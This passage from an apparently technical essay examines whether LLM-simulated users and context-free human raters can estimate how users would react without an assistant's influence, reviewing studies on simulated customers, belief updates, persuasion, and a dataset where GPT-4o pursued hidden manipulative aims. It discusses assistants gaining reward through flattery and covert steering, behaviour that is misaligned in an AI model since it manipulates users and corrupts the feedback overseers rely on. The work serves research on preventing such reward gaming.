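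More detailed personas helped only a little. In the same dataset, with an empty persona, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variation between people. This rose to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a full record of earlier surveys. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained at most 3.4% with the full record. Training on people's answers made models worse at predicting particular responses in both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could test it.

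Political questions were an exception. In the dataset with repeated answers, the simulated participants recovered about a quarter of people's particular responses to questions about whether they supported various policies, and less than a hundredth of those to the other questions. Personas probably help most when they contain information relevant to the reply. For the user with the business plan, including their experience of running a business should help more than including a personality score.

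Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain why simulated users can be accurate about averages without being accurate about individuals, and vice versa. Shuffling the simulated verdicts among the participants would leave the averages unchanged but destroy all information about individuals. A simulated user that is always 20 points too harsh gets every average wrong but can still predict who likes a reply more than others do. A small sample of real verdicts can correct this level error, but that correction cannot restore missing information about individuals.

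### How much individual accuracy a reward needs

A developer choosing between two assistants needs only the average reaction to each, but the difference must be large enough for simulated users to rank them reliably. In *PRISM-X*, simulated users swapped the top two. A training reward is given for one reply to one user, so an overall average is not enough to set it.

Suppose half of all users want blunt criticism of their business plan, half want gentle criticism, and their messages reveal which they prefer. Suppose also that users approve of criticism 80% of the time when it is in their preferred style and 40% of the time when it is in the other. Each style then has an average approval rate of 60%. A simulated user that approves of both styles 60% of the time, regardless of which user it is copying, matches these averages exactly.

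If β is 4 and the assistant initially uses both styles equally often, training on the correct rewards would make it use each user's preferred style 83% of the time, raising approval from 60% to 73%. Training on the averaged rewards would teach it nothing about which users to treat bluntly, so approval would stay at 60%.

However, the reward only has to be right on average across users who look alike to the assistant, not for every person. Errors unrelated to anything the assistant can observe slow training but average out over many conversations. A τ of 0.11 doesn't show how much of the error would average out this way.

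Making a simulated user match a particular person also risks letting the effects of flattery into the estimate of how that person would have reacted without it. The simulated user needs information about the person, and much of what a developer has comes from messages the person wrote after being flattered.

### Simulated customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with agents that carry out tasks. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in τ-Bench, a test in which an agent handles requests such as returning an order. A program then checks whether the agent made the right changes to the shop's database and gave the customer the right information.

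GPT-4o was the agent in every conversation. It had also played the customer five times on each task, and the researchers used the agent's success rates in those runs to choose 18 tasks, three each at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which looks like a fairly good match.

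The match is worse within each level of difficulty. Seshadri and colleagues measured this with a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ_i w_i · |success with people at level i − success with simulated customers at level i|

Here w_i is the share of people's conversations at level i. Overestimates and underestimates can't cancel in this error, which was 15.1 percentage points, about three times the difference between the averages. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where every simulated attempt had failed, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where 60% of simulated attempts had succeeded.

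Part of the first discrepancy may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about one time in three, so some of the "impossible" tasks probably failed every time by chance. The same effect cannot easily explain the second discrepancy. The simulated success rate across all the retail tasks was about 68%, so repeating the 60% tasks would more likely have raised their rate than lowered it. With only three tasks per level, though, either result could depend on one unusual task.

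The match also varied between groups. These figures are for people aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |

Each group had about 40 people, so chance alone would produce a calibration error of several points, and the differences in this error between groups are uncertain. The difference in success between the two American dialects is better established. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and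 33.4%, although this age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. A reward based on one standard simulated customer would not reflect such differences, so an agent could earn a higher reward without improving for the people it serves worst.

The results also depend on which model plays the customer. The same agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer comparing two agents should therefore use the same simulator for both.

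These success rates do not measure users' approval. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 τ-Bench tasks, three people per task, and asked what they thought of the agent. The program had marked some of the conversations as failures, but people judged 70.6% of these successful.

Zhou and colleagues then put 31 simulators through the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who tended to give all the details at once and rarely got angry. This difference would distort a reward from simulated customers as well as the measured success rate. If customers volunteer everything, an agent gains nothing by learning to ask good questions, so the reward would undervalue a skill that real customers need.

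The researchers also had models rate the same conversations that people had rated, which rules out better service as the only reason simulated users are happier. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 1.11 points for how human-like the agent was and 0.83 points for willingness to use it again, but 0.15 points lower for task success. A developer who combined such ratings into one reward would have to correct each one separately.

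Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator out of 100 for how closely it resembled people in behaviour, ratings and results. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with the others. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and GPT-4o scored 71.2. More capable models were more realistic within OpenAI's series but not reliably in other families. Two simulators trained specifically to imitate users did worse, with UserLM-8b at 62.0 and a version of HumanLM at 46.9, probably because they had trouble following complicated instructions about the role. A prompt based on the researchers' findings made some behaviours more realistic but lowered the overall score from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks.

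In both τ-Bench experiments, people played customers, so nobody had a real order at stake. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a test on medical questions in which a simulated user replaced each human participant. The assistants again did better with simulated users, and these results correlated only weakly with the results from people, so even comparing averages could have misled a developer.

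### Relying on a confident answer

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested a simpler reaction, whether someone accepts an answer or looks it up. They tried to reproduce Rel-A.I., a 2025 experiment by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues. In that experiment, 50 people saw a question and only the beginning of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's". Participants then chose whether to rely on the agent or find the answer themselves. Zhou and colleagues published 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five subjects and three degrees of confidence.

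Wang and Hu put the same 90 questions to open models with up to 72 billion parameters. In one version, the models wrote their decision. In the other, the researchers measured the probability of each option, labelled A or B, and averaged over both orders of the options. Averaged over the five subjects, some of the results were:

| | Confident | Moderately confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% |
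| Mistral Small (option probabilities) | 43% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (option probabilities) | 35% | 22% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (written decisions) | 93% | 93% | 77% |

Among the models tested by option probabilities, Mistral Small came closest to people, with an average error of 22.5 percentage points across the 15 rates. Its effect error was larger. Confident wording raised people's reliance by 77 points compared with unsure wording, but raised Mistral Small's by only 32. GPT-6 Luna also responded too little to the assistant's stance in Huang's comparison. If an assistant were rewarded whenever the user relied on it, training with Mistral Small as the simulated user would understate how much sounding certain increases that reward with real people.

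People also relied on the agent somewhat more in mathematics than in law. When Mistral Small simulated the users, its error on such differences between subjects averaged 8.3 points, which is worse than the 4.6-point error from assuming that the subject makes no difference. Wang and Hu estimate that a repeat of the experiment with 50 new people would differ from the original by about 3.5 points.

Reducing one kind of error can increase another. When Wang and Hu gave Phi-3.5-mini a variety of personas, its average error on the 15 rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error on the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2.

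The evidence is limited because the original experiment was small, its individual decisions are not public, and Wang and Hu had to guess which wording went with which question. The models they tested were already old, and none was a frontier model. A current model might do much better at this task.

### The best case for simulation

The most favourable results come from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which uses 909 conversations in which 107 people got help with maths problems or writing from nine assistants. GPT-4o then played the users, with a profile of each person's style and, for writing, their preferences and background. A model rated the assistants in the simulated conversations. The researchers averaged each assistant's ratings by difficulty for maths and by document type for writing. The rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.77 for maths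 and 0.70 for writing, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 without profiles.

These profiles came from the real conversations, so a developer who wanted to simulate an uninfluenced user would have to collect similar information beforehand. Even a perfect profile might not predict individual ratings well. In the same data, 34 pairs of people had the same assistant and the same maths problem. Ratings differed within 85% of these pairs, and by more than one point out of ten within 56%.

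Simulated conversations were also very cheap, at about $0.10 each, while conversations with people cost $5.33 for maths and $6.50 for writing. At those prices, taking 1,000 users through both a flattering and a neutral opening would cost about $200 in simulation and more than $10,000 with people. Each opening would also need different people, because a person would remember the first one, but a simulated user can start again with no memory of it. A developer can repeat each branch a hundred times, change one sentence and rerun everything overnight.

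Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, to check whether the conclusions hold. Wang and colleagues use a statistical method that combines the two sources:

corrected average = average of many simulated verdicts + average of (human − simulated) in a smaller matched sample

For example, suppose simulated users approve a reply 60% of the time. In a sample with verdicts from both people and their simulated copies, the people approve it 45% of the time and the copies 58%. The copies overestimate approval by 13 points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 13 = 47%. This estimates the counterfactual reaction only if the people in the matched sample were uninfluenced, for instance because they heard a neutral opening.

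The number of participants this method saves depends on how accurately the simulation predicts individual people. If simulated verdicts explain a share R² of the differences between people, the method reduces the number of people needed by at most that share. GPT-4.1 with full personas reached an R² of 4.4%, so a study that needed 1,000 people would still need about 956. In practice, Wang and colleagues found that small human samples often brought no stable gain in precision.

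The strongest reason to use simulated users is that they can go through both branches of a conversation. How useful this is depends on whether an assistant's words change simulated users' minds as much as they change people's.

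## Whether simulated users change their minds as people do

Results so far are mixed on how strongly simulated users respond to an assistant compared with real people. Chen's simulated customers responded too strongly to a sales pitch, Huang's main simulator responded too little to contradiction, and the simulated users in *PRISM-X* responded to sycophancy about as strongly as people did. A more direct test is to measure how much a message changes people's beliefs, then check whether it changes simulated people's beliefs by the same amount. The answer matters most to a developer who plans to estimate how much an assistant influenced a user and subtract that from the user's real reaction.

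### Realistic answers, wrong effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Most participants did one of 11 short interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to future generations, and a control group did none. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and could do some work to have up to eight trees planted.

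Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) predicted each participant's answers from their profile and the text of any intervention. Li and Ji compared the models with two standard regression methods, which learn from participants' real answers. A *treatment effect* is the difference an intervention makes to the average answer, and an effect error is an error in estimating that difference.

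| Average error, in points out of 100 | Individual answers | Treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

On individual answers, the models' errors were on average only 1.07 times as large as the regressions' errors, but on treatment effects they were 2.10 times as large. The measured effects are uncertain because each group averaged only about 80 people per country. Even a perfect simulator would miss them by a few points, so much of the regressions' error may be noise.

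A simulator's accuracy on individual answers is weak evidence that it gets a message's effect right, because people differ from one another far more than a short message changes them. Suppose a message raises everyone's belief by 3 points, and predictions for individuals are typically off by 25 points. A simulator that ignored the message would predict individual answers almost as accurately as one that got the effect exactly right.

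Improving realism can make the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose prompts using only the control group, as a developer would have to if nobody had measured the true effects. The most realistic answers came from a *few-shot* prompt, which showed the model the real answers of six similar people. Across three models and three outcomes, this prompt increased the effect error in eight of the nine combinations. For tree planting, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt had the model work out the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting their answers. It reduced the effect error in eight of the nine combinations, but a developer selecting for realism would not reliably have picked it.

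Realism also did not indicate where the estimated effects were accurate. Across countries, the correlation between errors on individual answers and errors on effects was 0.10. Li and Ji found no consistent relationship in two further experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries. All three experiments concerned climate change, and the models were small and are now old, so the size of the errors may not carry over to current models. The reason for the mismatch does carry over, though. A developer who picks the simulator that best reproduces logged reactions has not tested whether it responds correctly to influence.

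### Actions that follow attitudes too closely

The largest errors were in tree planting, the only outcome that required participants to do something. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated at 0.11 with the number of trees they earned. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the few-shot prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values, even though the model predicted beliefs and actions in separate runs.

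The same happened with the effects of the interventions. In the real experiment, how much an intervention changed beliefs was almost unrelated to how much it changed actions (a correlation of −0.03). Among simulated participants given the prompt about values, the correlation was 0.82, so the interventions that persuaded them more also tended to get them to do more work.

Li and Ji then edited three of the interventions. Reversing the argument about scientific consensus reduced the model's overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.5 points, so the simulated beliefs responded to what the text argued. The model's error on tree planting did not follow this pattern. It rose by 3.5 points when the researchers only removed the text's persuasive force, and fell by 1.3 points when they reversed it.

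Telling the model that beliefs and actions are unrelated made its estimates for tree planting worse for all three interventions. Telling it that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes helped with one intervention, made no difference to another and increased the error on the third by 8 points. The close link between attitudes and behaviour in the models' estimates is therefore only part of the problem. The models also seem unable to predict which interventions lead people to act.

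Giving a thumbs-up, buying something and coming back the next day are also actions. If flattery improves a user's opinion of an assistant but hardly changes how often they click thumbs-up, a simulated user of this kind would click too often after flattery. The error may be smaller for clicks than for trees, because people may be readier to act on a good opinion when doing so takes as little effort as a click.

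### Knowing where someone started

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) examined how individual people's views changed. They used a five-point scale to record the views of 391 people in the UK on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after the participants read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, simulated each person.

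When the models were given a participant's real starting view, five of the six showed no significant overall bias. Their predictions for individuals were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points, and the sixth model's were off by 0.90. When the models estimated the starting view from demographics and personality, all six got the final views wrong. Adding demographics and personality to a known starting view made no consistent difference.

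The lack of overall bias also hides errors in opposite directions that cancel out. Half of the participants saw a statement in favour of a basic income and half saw one against it. After the comments, real people's support fell by 0.43 points among those who saw the statement in favour and by 0.36 among those who saw the one against. The corresponding falls were 0.50 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.6's simulated participants, and 0.54 and 0.05 for Gemini 3 Flash's. The wording of the statement changed how far the simulated participants moved, but had no significant effect on real ones.

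The models also changed their views more often than people did, but in smaller steps. Many people did not change their views at all. This difference matters if users click thumbs-up only once their opinion passes some threshold. A few large shifts could then produce many extra clicks, while small shifts spread over everyone might produce almost none, even if the average change in opinion is the same.

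### Which replies change a mind

A developer also needs to know which of an assistant's messages influenced the user. Pohl and colleagues asked participants to rank the comments by how convincing they were, and the models' rankings were essentially unrelated to people's. A larger test comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and publicly mark any reply that changes their view.

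Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from this forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models played the poster, read one reply at a time and decided whether it had changed their mind. The researchers measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

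The models' agreement scores ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is guessing. Half of the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement is 50%, and the models matched the posters in roughly 54 to 59% of cases. GPT-5.5 did best, but it changed its mind only 18 percentage points more often after successful replies than after unsuccessful ones.

The models made similar numbers of mistakes but in different directions. The last column below follows from the two error rates.

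| | Unmoved when the poster was persuaded | Persuaded when the poster was unmoved | Replies that persuaded the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 30.9% | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.7% | 21.8% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8.0% | 37.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as an observer | 38.2% | 8.6% | 20.4% |

Of the eight models, three were too resistant, four (including GPT-5.5) were too easily persuaded, and MiniMax was balanced. In the last row, the models predicted the poster's response instead of playing the poster, and this change of prompt made all eight too resistant. A developer could therefore get opposite estimates of influence from the same model, depending on whether they asked "has this changed your mind?" or "would this change the user's mind?"

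Some of the disagreement was unavoidable. The models had no information about the posters beyond the post, and posters may not mark every reply that persuades them. A model that predicted most replies would fail would also look too resistant in a sample where half succeeded. But the models' answers agreed with one another much more than with people's, so the models share some errors that averaging several of them would not remove.

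The models shared some errors. Replies that used different words from the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. Purely emotional replies persuaded 41.7% of posters but only 24.3% of the simulated ones, though just 1% of the replies, or about 60, were purely emotional. A developer who relied on these models could underestimate how much an assistant influences users by playing on their emotions.

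### A simulator that keeps track of beliefs

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built a simulator that stores its beliefs as numbers. Each claim has a small network of related beliefs. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, one of these might be that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each message from the persuader into separate arguments and scores them. A fixed rule then updates the odds of each belief that an argument supports:

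new odds = old odds × (1 + f · u)

Here u runs from 0 to 1 and measures how clearly the argument supports the belief. The force f depends on how relevant the argument is and on whether this user responds more to reasoning, emotion or authority. For example, a fully supportive argument with a force of 0.5 raises a belief from 30% to 39%. An argument against the belief divides the odds instead. The language model then writes the user's reply from the updated beliefs.

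Moore and colleagues had 171 people talk to GPT-5. Conversations in which GPT-5 argued about the claim changed people's beliefs significantly more than control conversations on other topics, though only nine people were in the control group. To test the simulator, they used 84 further conversations, all about social media. They started it from each person's initial beliefs and compared the result with the final beliefs of another person who had started with similar beliefs. This comparison was possible in 76 cases. The average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly the same as the 0.145 for a plainly prompted model.

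The simulator did better on a test of human-likeness, scoring 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the plain model. But GPT-5.4 was the judge, and Veyret and colleagues found that a model can rate simulated customers above real ones.

The clearest difference appeared when the persuader offered no arguments and just repeated that the claim was true or false. This changed the plain model's beliefs by 7.6 percentage points more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation, repetition moved it by 89 points and real arguments by less than one. The belief-tracking simulator moved 6.9 points less with repetition than with arguments, probably because its rule gives little weight to a message without reasoning, emotion or authority. Moore and colleagues did not test repetition on people, but people seem unlikely to find it more convincing than arguments.

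Storing beliefs as numbers would also let a developer carry a user's state from the baseline conversation to the real reply without copying a transcript. But the network covers only beliefs about the claim. It leaves out trust in the speaker, and raising that trust is probably one of the main ways flattery works. Each claim also needs its own network, and building one for every subject users raise may be impractical.

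Another difficulty is that an estimate based on the average user would be wrong for almost everyone. Across the 84 conversations in the human data, 44 people hardly changed their minds. The other 40 moved by 44 percentage points on average, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back.

### Predicting hidden influence

Participants in these experiments knew that someone was trying to persuade them, or at least that they were reading one side of an argument. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied influence that users did not know about. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between 1,035 people and GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the assistant had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user dependent on it or selling something. In others, it had a hidden benevolent aim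 or no hidden aim. Each person rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

Four models then read each conversation and the participant's first rating, and predicted the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46 and was highest for GPT-4o. Adding the participant's demographics and personality noticeably helped only one model.

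These correlations make the predictions look better than they are. Ratings changed by almost 16 points on average, in one direction or the other, so a forecast that nobody would change their mind would be off by the same amount. GPT-4o was off by 14.3 points, DeepSeek-V3.1 by 15.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash by 15.9 and Llama 3.1 70B by 16.6. The models were better at predicting the average change, with errors between 0.1 and 2.8 points. GPT-4o predicted too little change, and Gemini and Llama predicted too much.

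The models also had an easier task than a developer would. They knew the participant's real starting point and could read everything the participant wrote in response. They predicted the change since the start of the conversation, whereas a developer needs to compare that change with the one in the baseline conversation, because a neutral assistant might also have changed the user's mind.

Scores for how manipulative the assistant's messages are would be a poor guide to how much to subtract for each one. Shen and colleagues tried several existing methods for detecting manipulation, and almost none of the scores were related to how far people's beliefs moved. The best was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of 0.14. Obvious manipulation often fails, and detectors can miss subtle steering that works.

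### When a wrong estimate matters

If a developer subtracts an estimate of influence from a real reaction, any error in the estimate goes straight into the reward:

observed reaction − estimated influence = counterfactual reaction + (true influence − estimated influence)

In the business plan example, flattery raises approval of the bad reply from 0.265 to 0.655, so its true influence is 0.39. After a neutral opening, there is no influence to subtract.

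| Estimated influence of flattery | Reward for bad reply after flattery | Gain from flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.195 (half the true value) | 0.460 | 0.195 |
| 0.390 (correct) | 0.265 | 0 |
| 0.585 (half as much again) | 0.070 | −0.195 |

An underestimate causes leakage. An overestimate is also harmful because, besides penalizing flattery, it would penalize an assistant for changing a user's mind with a sound argument.

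A simulator that is right on average can still distort training if it misjudges particular kinds of influence. Suppose it underestimates the influence of emotional appeals by 0.2 and overestimates that of technical arguments by 0.2. With β at 4, training would multiply the odds of emotional appeals relative to technical arguments by exp(4 × 0.4), or about 5, even if the two deserved the same reward. Training would favour whatever kind of influence the simulator underestimates, so the lack of overall bias that Pohl and colleagues found in five models is not very reassuring.

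The table uses figures from the simulated recommender that Carroll and colleagues studied in 2022 to show how subtraction can fail. It compares two methods, estimating the baseline score directly and subtracting estimated influence from real engagement, for versions of the recommender trained with and without a penalty for shifting users' preferences.

| | Engagement only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
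| Real engagement | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| True score by baseline preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Estimated score by baseline preferences | 2.05 | 3.88 |
| True influence | 8.58 | 0.71 |
| Estimated influence | 3.53 | 1.54 |
| Real engagement minus estimated influence | 3.96 | 3.74 |

Unlike the direct estimate, subtraction ranks the two versions in the wrong order. This is because the network detected less than half of the first version's influence, so the rest stayed in the score.

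A developer can avoid this problem by having the simulated user judge the reply from a frozen initial state, instead of using the real reaction. Nobody then has to estimate what the flattery did. Suppose everyone starts out sceptical, but the simulator wrongly makes one user in five deferential. The bad reply then scores 0.33 instead of 0.20 whether or not the opening is flattering, so flattery still gains nothing. However, the mistake reduces a good reply's advantage from 0.60 to 0.50.

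With a default policy as the baseline, the simulator only has to estimate the neutral opening's influence. If it halves that influence too, the bad reply's reward falls by about 0.03 after either opening, a much smaller error than the 0.195 in the first row of the flattery table.

Both approaches need an accurate starting point. The models tested by Pohl and colleagues could not infer from a profile what users thought before the conversation, which suggests asking users directly beforehand. Besides locking in old preferences, freezing the initial state can leave a user unhappy. In their later work on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that judged everything by his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

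Even with the user's state frozen, one judgment still depends on how easily the simulated user is persuaded, because the user has to react to the reply itself. A simulated user that believes whatever the assistant repeats may approve a bad reply because the assistant insists in it that the business plan is excellent.

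## Raters who see the reply without the conversation

A developer who does not trust simulated users can instead show the reply to people who never saw the earlier turns. The main argument for using these fresh raters is that the earlier turns cannot have made them deferential. The original user cannot fill this role, because nobody can make them forget the flattery.

### What withholding the conversation guarantees

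With a fresh rater, nobody has to estimate how much the flattery changed the user. Suppose raters see only a reply, y, and some background, c, that the assistant had no chance to influence. Their average approval then depends on nothing else:

approval(y, c) after flattery = approval(y, c) after a neutral opening

For any given reply, the assistant therefore gains nothing by flattering the user first. This holds however strong the influence was, even for kinds of influence that nobody has thought to measure. Decoupled approval also removes the benefit of flattery, but its judge may still be a user who has been flattered.

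In the business plan example, sceptical fresh raters' approval rates are so close to the correct ones that training on their ratings would produce nearly the same assistant.

The guarantee applies only to a given reply, and flattery can also change what the user asks next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of users ask for help with a resignation letter after flattery, but only 10% do after a neutral opening. The rest ask whether they can afford the rent. Letters are easier to write well, so fresh raters approve 80% of letters and 60% of answers about rent. The assistant's average reward is then 0.74 after flattery and 0.62 after a neutral opening, although no rater has seen a compliment. The true counterfactual reaction would have the same weakness, because it also takes the actual reply as given.

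### Film recommendations with and without context

Fresh raters also lack information they need. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, measured the effect of this with 40 dialogues in which one person asked another to recommend a film. The dialogues were typically 10 or 11 messages long. American crowd workers judged one of the recommender's replies from each dialogue, saying whether it was relevant to the user's request and whether it was very, somewhat or not useful. Some workers saw only the latest exchange, some also saw part of the earlier dialogue, and some saw all of it. Three workers rated each reply in each of these conditions.

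Raters who had not seen the earlier dialogue judged more replies relevant and more replies useful than raters who had. Siro and colleagues think the raters without context lacked evidence for a lower rating. For example, if a user asks for something similar to an earlier film, a rater who does not know which film it was has no grounds for objecting to the reply.

The table shows how well the raters in each condition agreed with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

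| Raters saw the latest exchange and | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| part of the earlier dialogue | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| all of the earlier dialogue | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| the user's first request for a film | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| a summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Context also changed the labels. Only 61% of relevance labels were the same with no context as with full context. For usefulness, only 15% were the same, which is below the one in three expected from random ratings on a three-point scale.

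This extra generosity is greatest for replies that only context could show to be bad, so it distorts comparisons between replies as well as the overall level of approval. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user said early on that they can't stand horror films. Raters who know this approve 80% of other recommendations and 20% of horror films, while raters who don't know it approve 70% of both. If β is 4 and the assistant initially recommends each equally often, training on the informed raters would make it avoid horror 92% of the time, but training on the uninformed raters would leave it at 50%. It would not learn to use what the user had told it.

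When rating usefulness, raters in every condition also saw the user's next message, which often revealed whether the user liked the recommendation. This helped them agree even without context, but a fresh rater must not see that message, because it contains the reaction the rating is meant to replace.

### Showing raters the user's first message

Raters agreed most on both questions when they saw the user's first request quoted, even more than when they saw the whole dialogue. Siro and colleagues conclude that quoting the request can produce ratings about as consistent as showing the full dialogue, while giving raters much less to read.

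The first message also helps a developer who wants to exclude influence, because the user wrote it before the assistant had said anything. A summary covers everything that followed. In the business plan example, it might read "The user is confident in the plan and about to resign." A rater may then treat the decision as settled and approve a reply that helps carry it out. This is leakage, because the summary includes the result of flattery that the rater has not seen. The same can happen when a model reads the conversation and states what the user wants.

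Siro and colleagues did not design their experiment to test for influence. They searched the user's first three messages for phrases such as "looking for", so the request they quoted sometimes came after the other person had replied. A developer testing for influence should use only what the user wrote before the assistant's first turn.

High agreement also does not prove that the raters were right. Raters who saw the first request found 60% of the replies not useful, compared with 45% for raters who saw a summary. No ratings from the original film seekers were available, so nobody knows which figure is closer to what they thought. The usefulness ratings from raters who saw the summary were closer to those in the other conditions, and Siro and colleagues suggest that raters who saw the first request may sometimes have agreed on the wrong label.

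Film seekers also tend to state their preferences early and stick to them, but the user with the business plan may begin with "Can you look at my café idea?" and mention the rent, the location and their savings only later. A rater who sees just the opening message cannot tell that a reply has ignored the rent. Showing the rater more of the conversation reduces such mistakes, but it also gives the conversation more ways to influence the rater.

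| The rater sees the reply and | What the rater may miss | How earlier influence can get in |
|---|---|---|
| the user's latest message | Everything the user explained earlier | The user wrote this message after the flattery |
| the user's first message | Later facts and changes of subject | Only through the reply |
| the first message and facts from later ones | Facts that the user or developer left out | Flattery may affect which facts the user gives |
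| a summary of the conversation | Emotion and detail | It may include beliefs and decisions that flattery produced |
| the whole conversation | Whatever the user never wrote down | The rater reads the flattery and the user's response to it |

As a compromise, a developer could give the rater facts from later messages, passing on "the rent is £2,000 a month" but leaving out "I'm sure this will work". Flattery can still affect which facts the user mentions. A flattered user may never mention the rival café next door, which a sceptical user would have brought up. The rater then sees a plan with fewer problems and approves more readily, so flattery is still partly rewarded. In the causal theory, the selected facts are a recanting witness, since they carry both useful information and the effects of influence.

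### A different person

A rater who sees all the context is still not the user. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) studied how far outsiders agree about what a user experienced. They analysed ratings of 200 dialogues from the same film collection, given by 117 people on 18 scales. Each rater read whole dialogues and tried to judge them from the film seeker's point of view.

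The researchers calculated the *reliability* of the ratings, which is the share of the variation that comes from differences between dialogues and not from differences between raters or from chance. For a single rater, it ranged from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for satisfaction and accuracy. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

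With about five raters per dialogue, as in this study, reliability rises to 0.41 for humanness and 0.69 for satisfaction. Reaching 0.9 would take about 66 raters for humanness and 21 for satisfaction. Raters disagree partly because some give lower marks than others for everything. A developer can remove that source of disagreement by having the same person rate all the replies being compared.

The raters also had trouble telling the scales apart. Dialogues that scored well on satisfaction usually scored well on trust and on willingness to use the recommender again, a pattern known as a *halo effect*. If a developer wants to treat trust as part of the delicate state and asks outsiders to rate it separately, their ratings may be little more than a second measure of satisfaction.

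Averaging many outside raters removes noise, but their average can still differ from what users think. For *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), three annotators re-rated 100 conversations that users of a task assistant had already rated, with 20 at each user rating from 1 to 5. The annotators were supposed to take the user's perspective, but their average was 2.7, compared with the users' 3.0. The researchers attribute the gap to the annotators' stricter standards. Stricter standards alone would cause a harmless level error if they applied equally to every reply.

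Some of the mismatch must come from users themselves, since people don't always repeat their own judgments. One participant in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, tried weeks later to reproduce the answers they had given about their own conversation. They matched 80.5% of their yes-or-no answers, slightly more than the 73.4% they averaged when predicting other participants' answers. This is one person and one conversation, so it is only weak evidence that we shouldn't expect raters to match users perfectly.

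### Needs that the user never states

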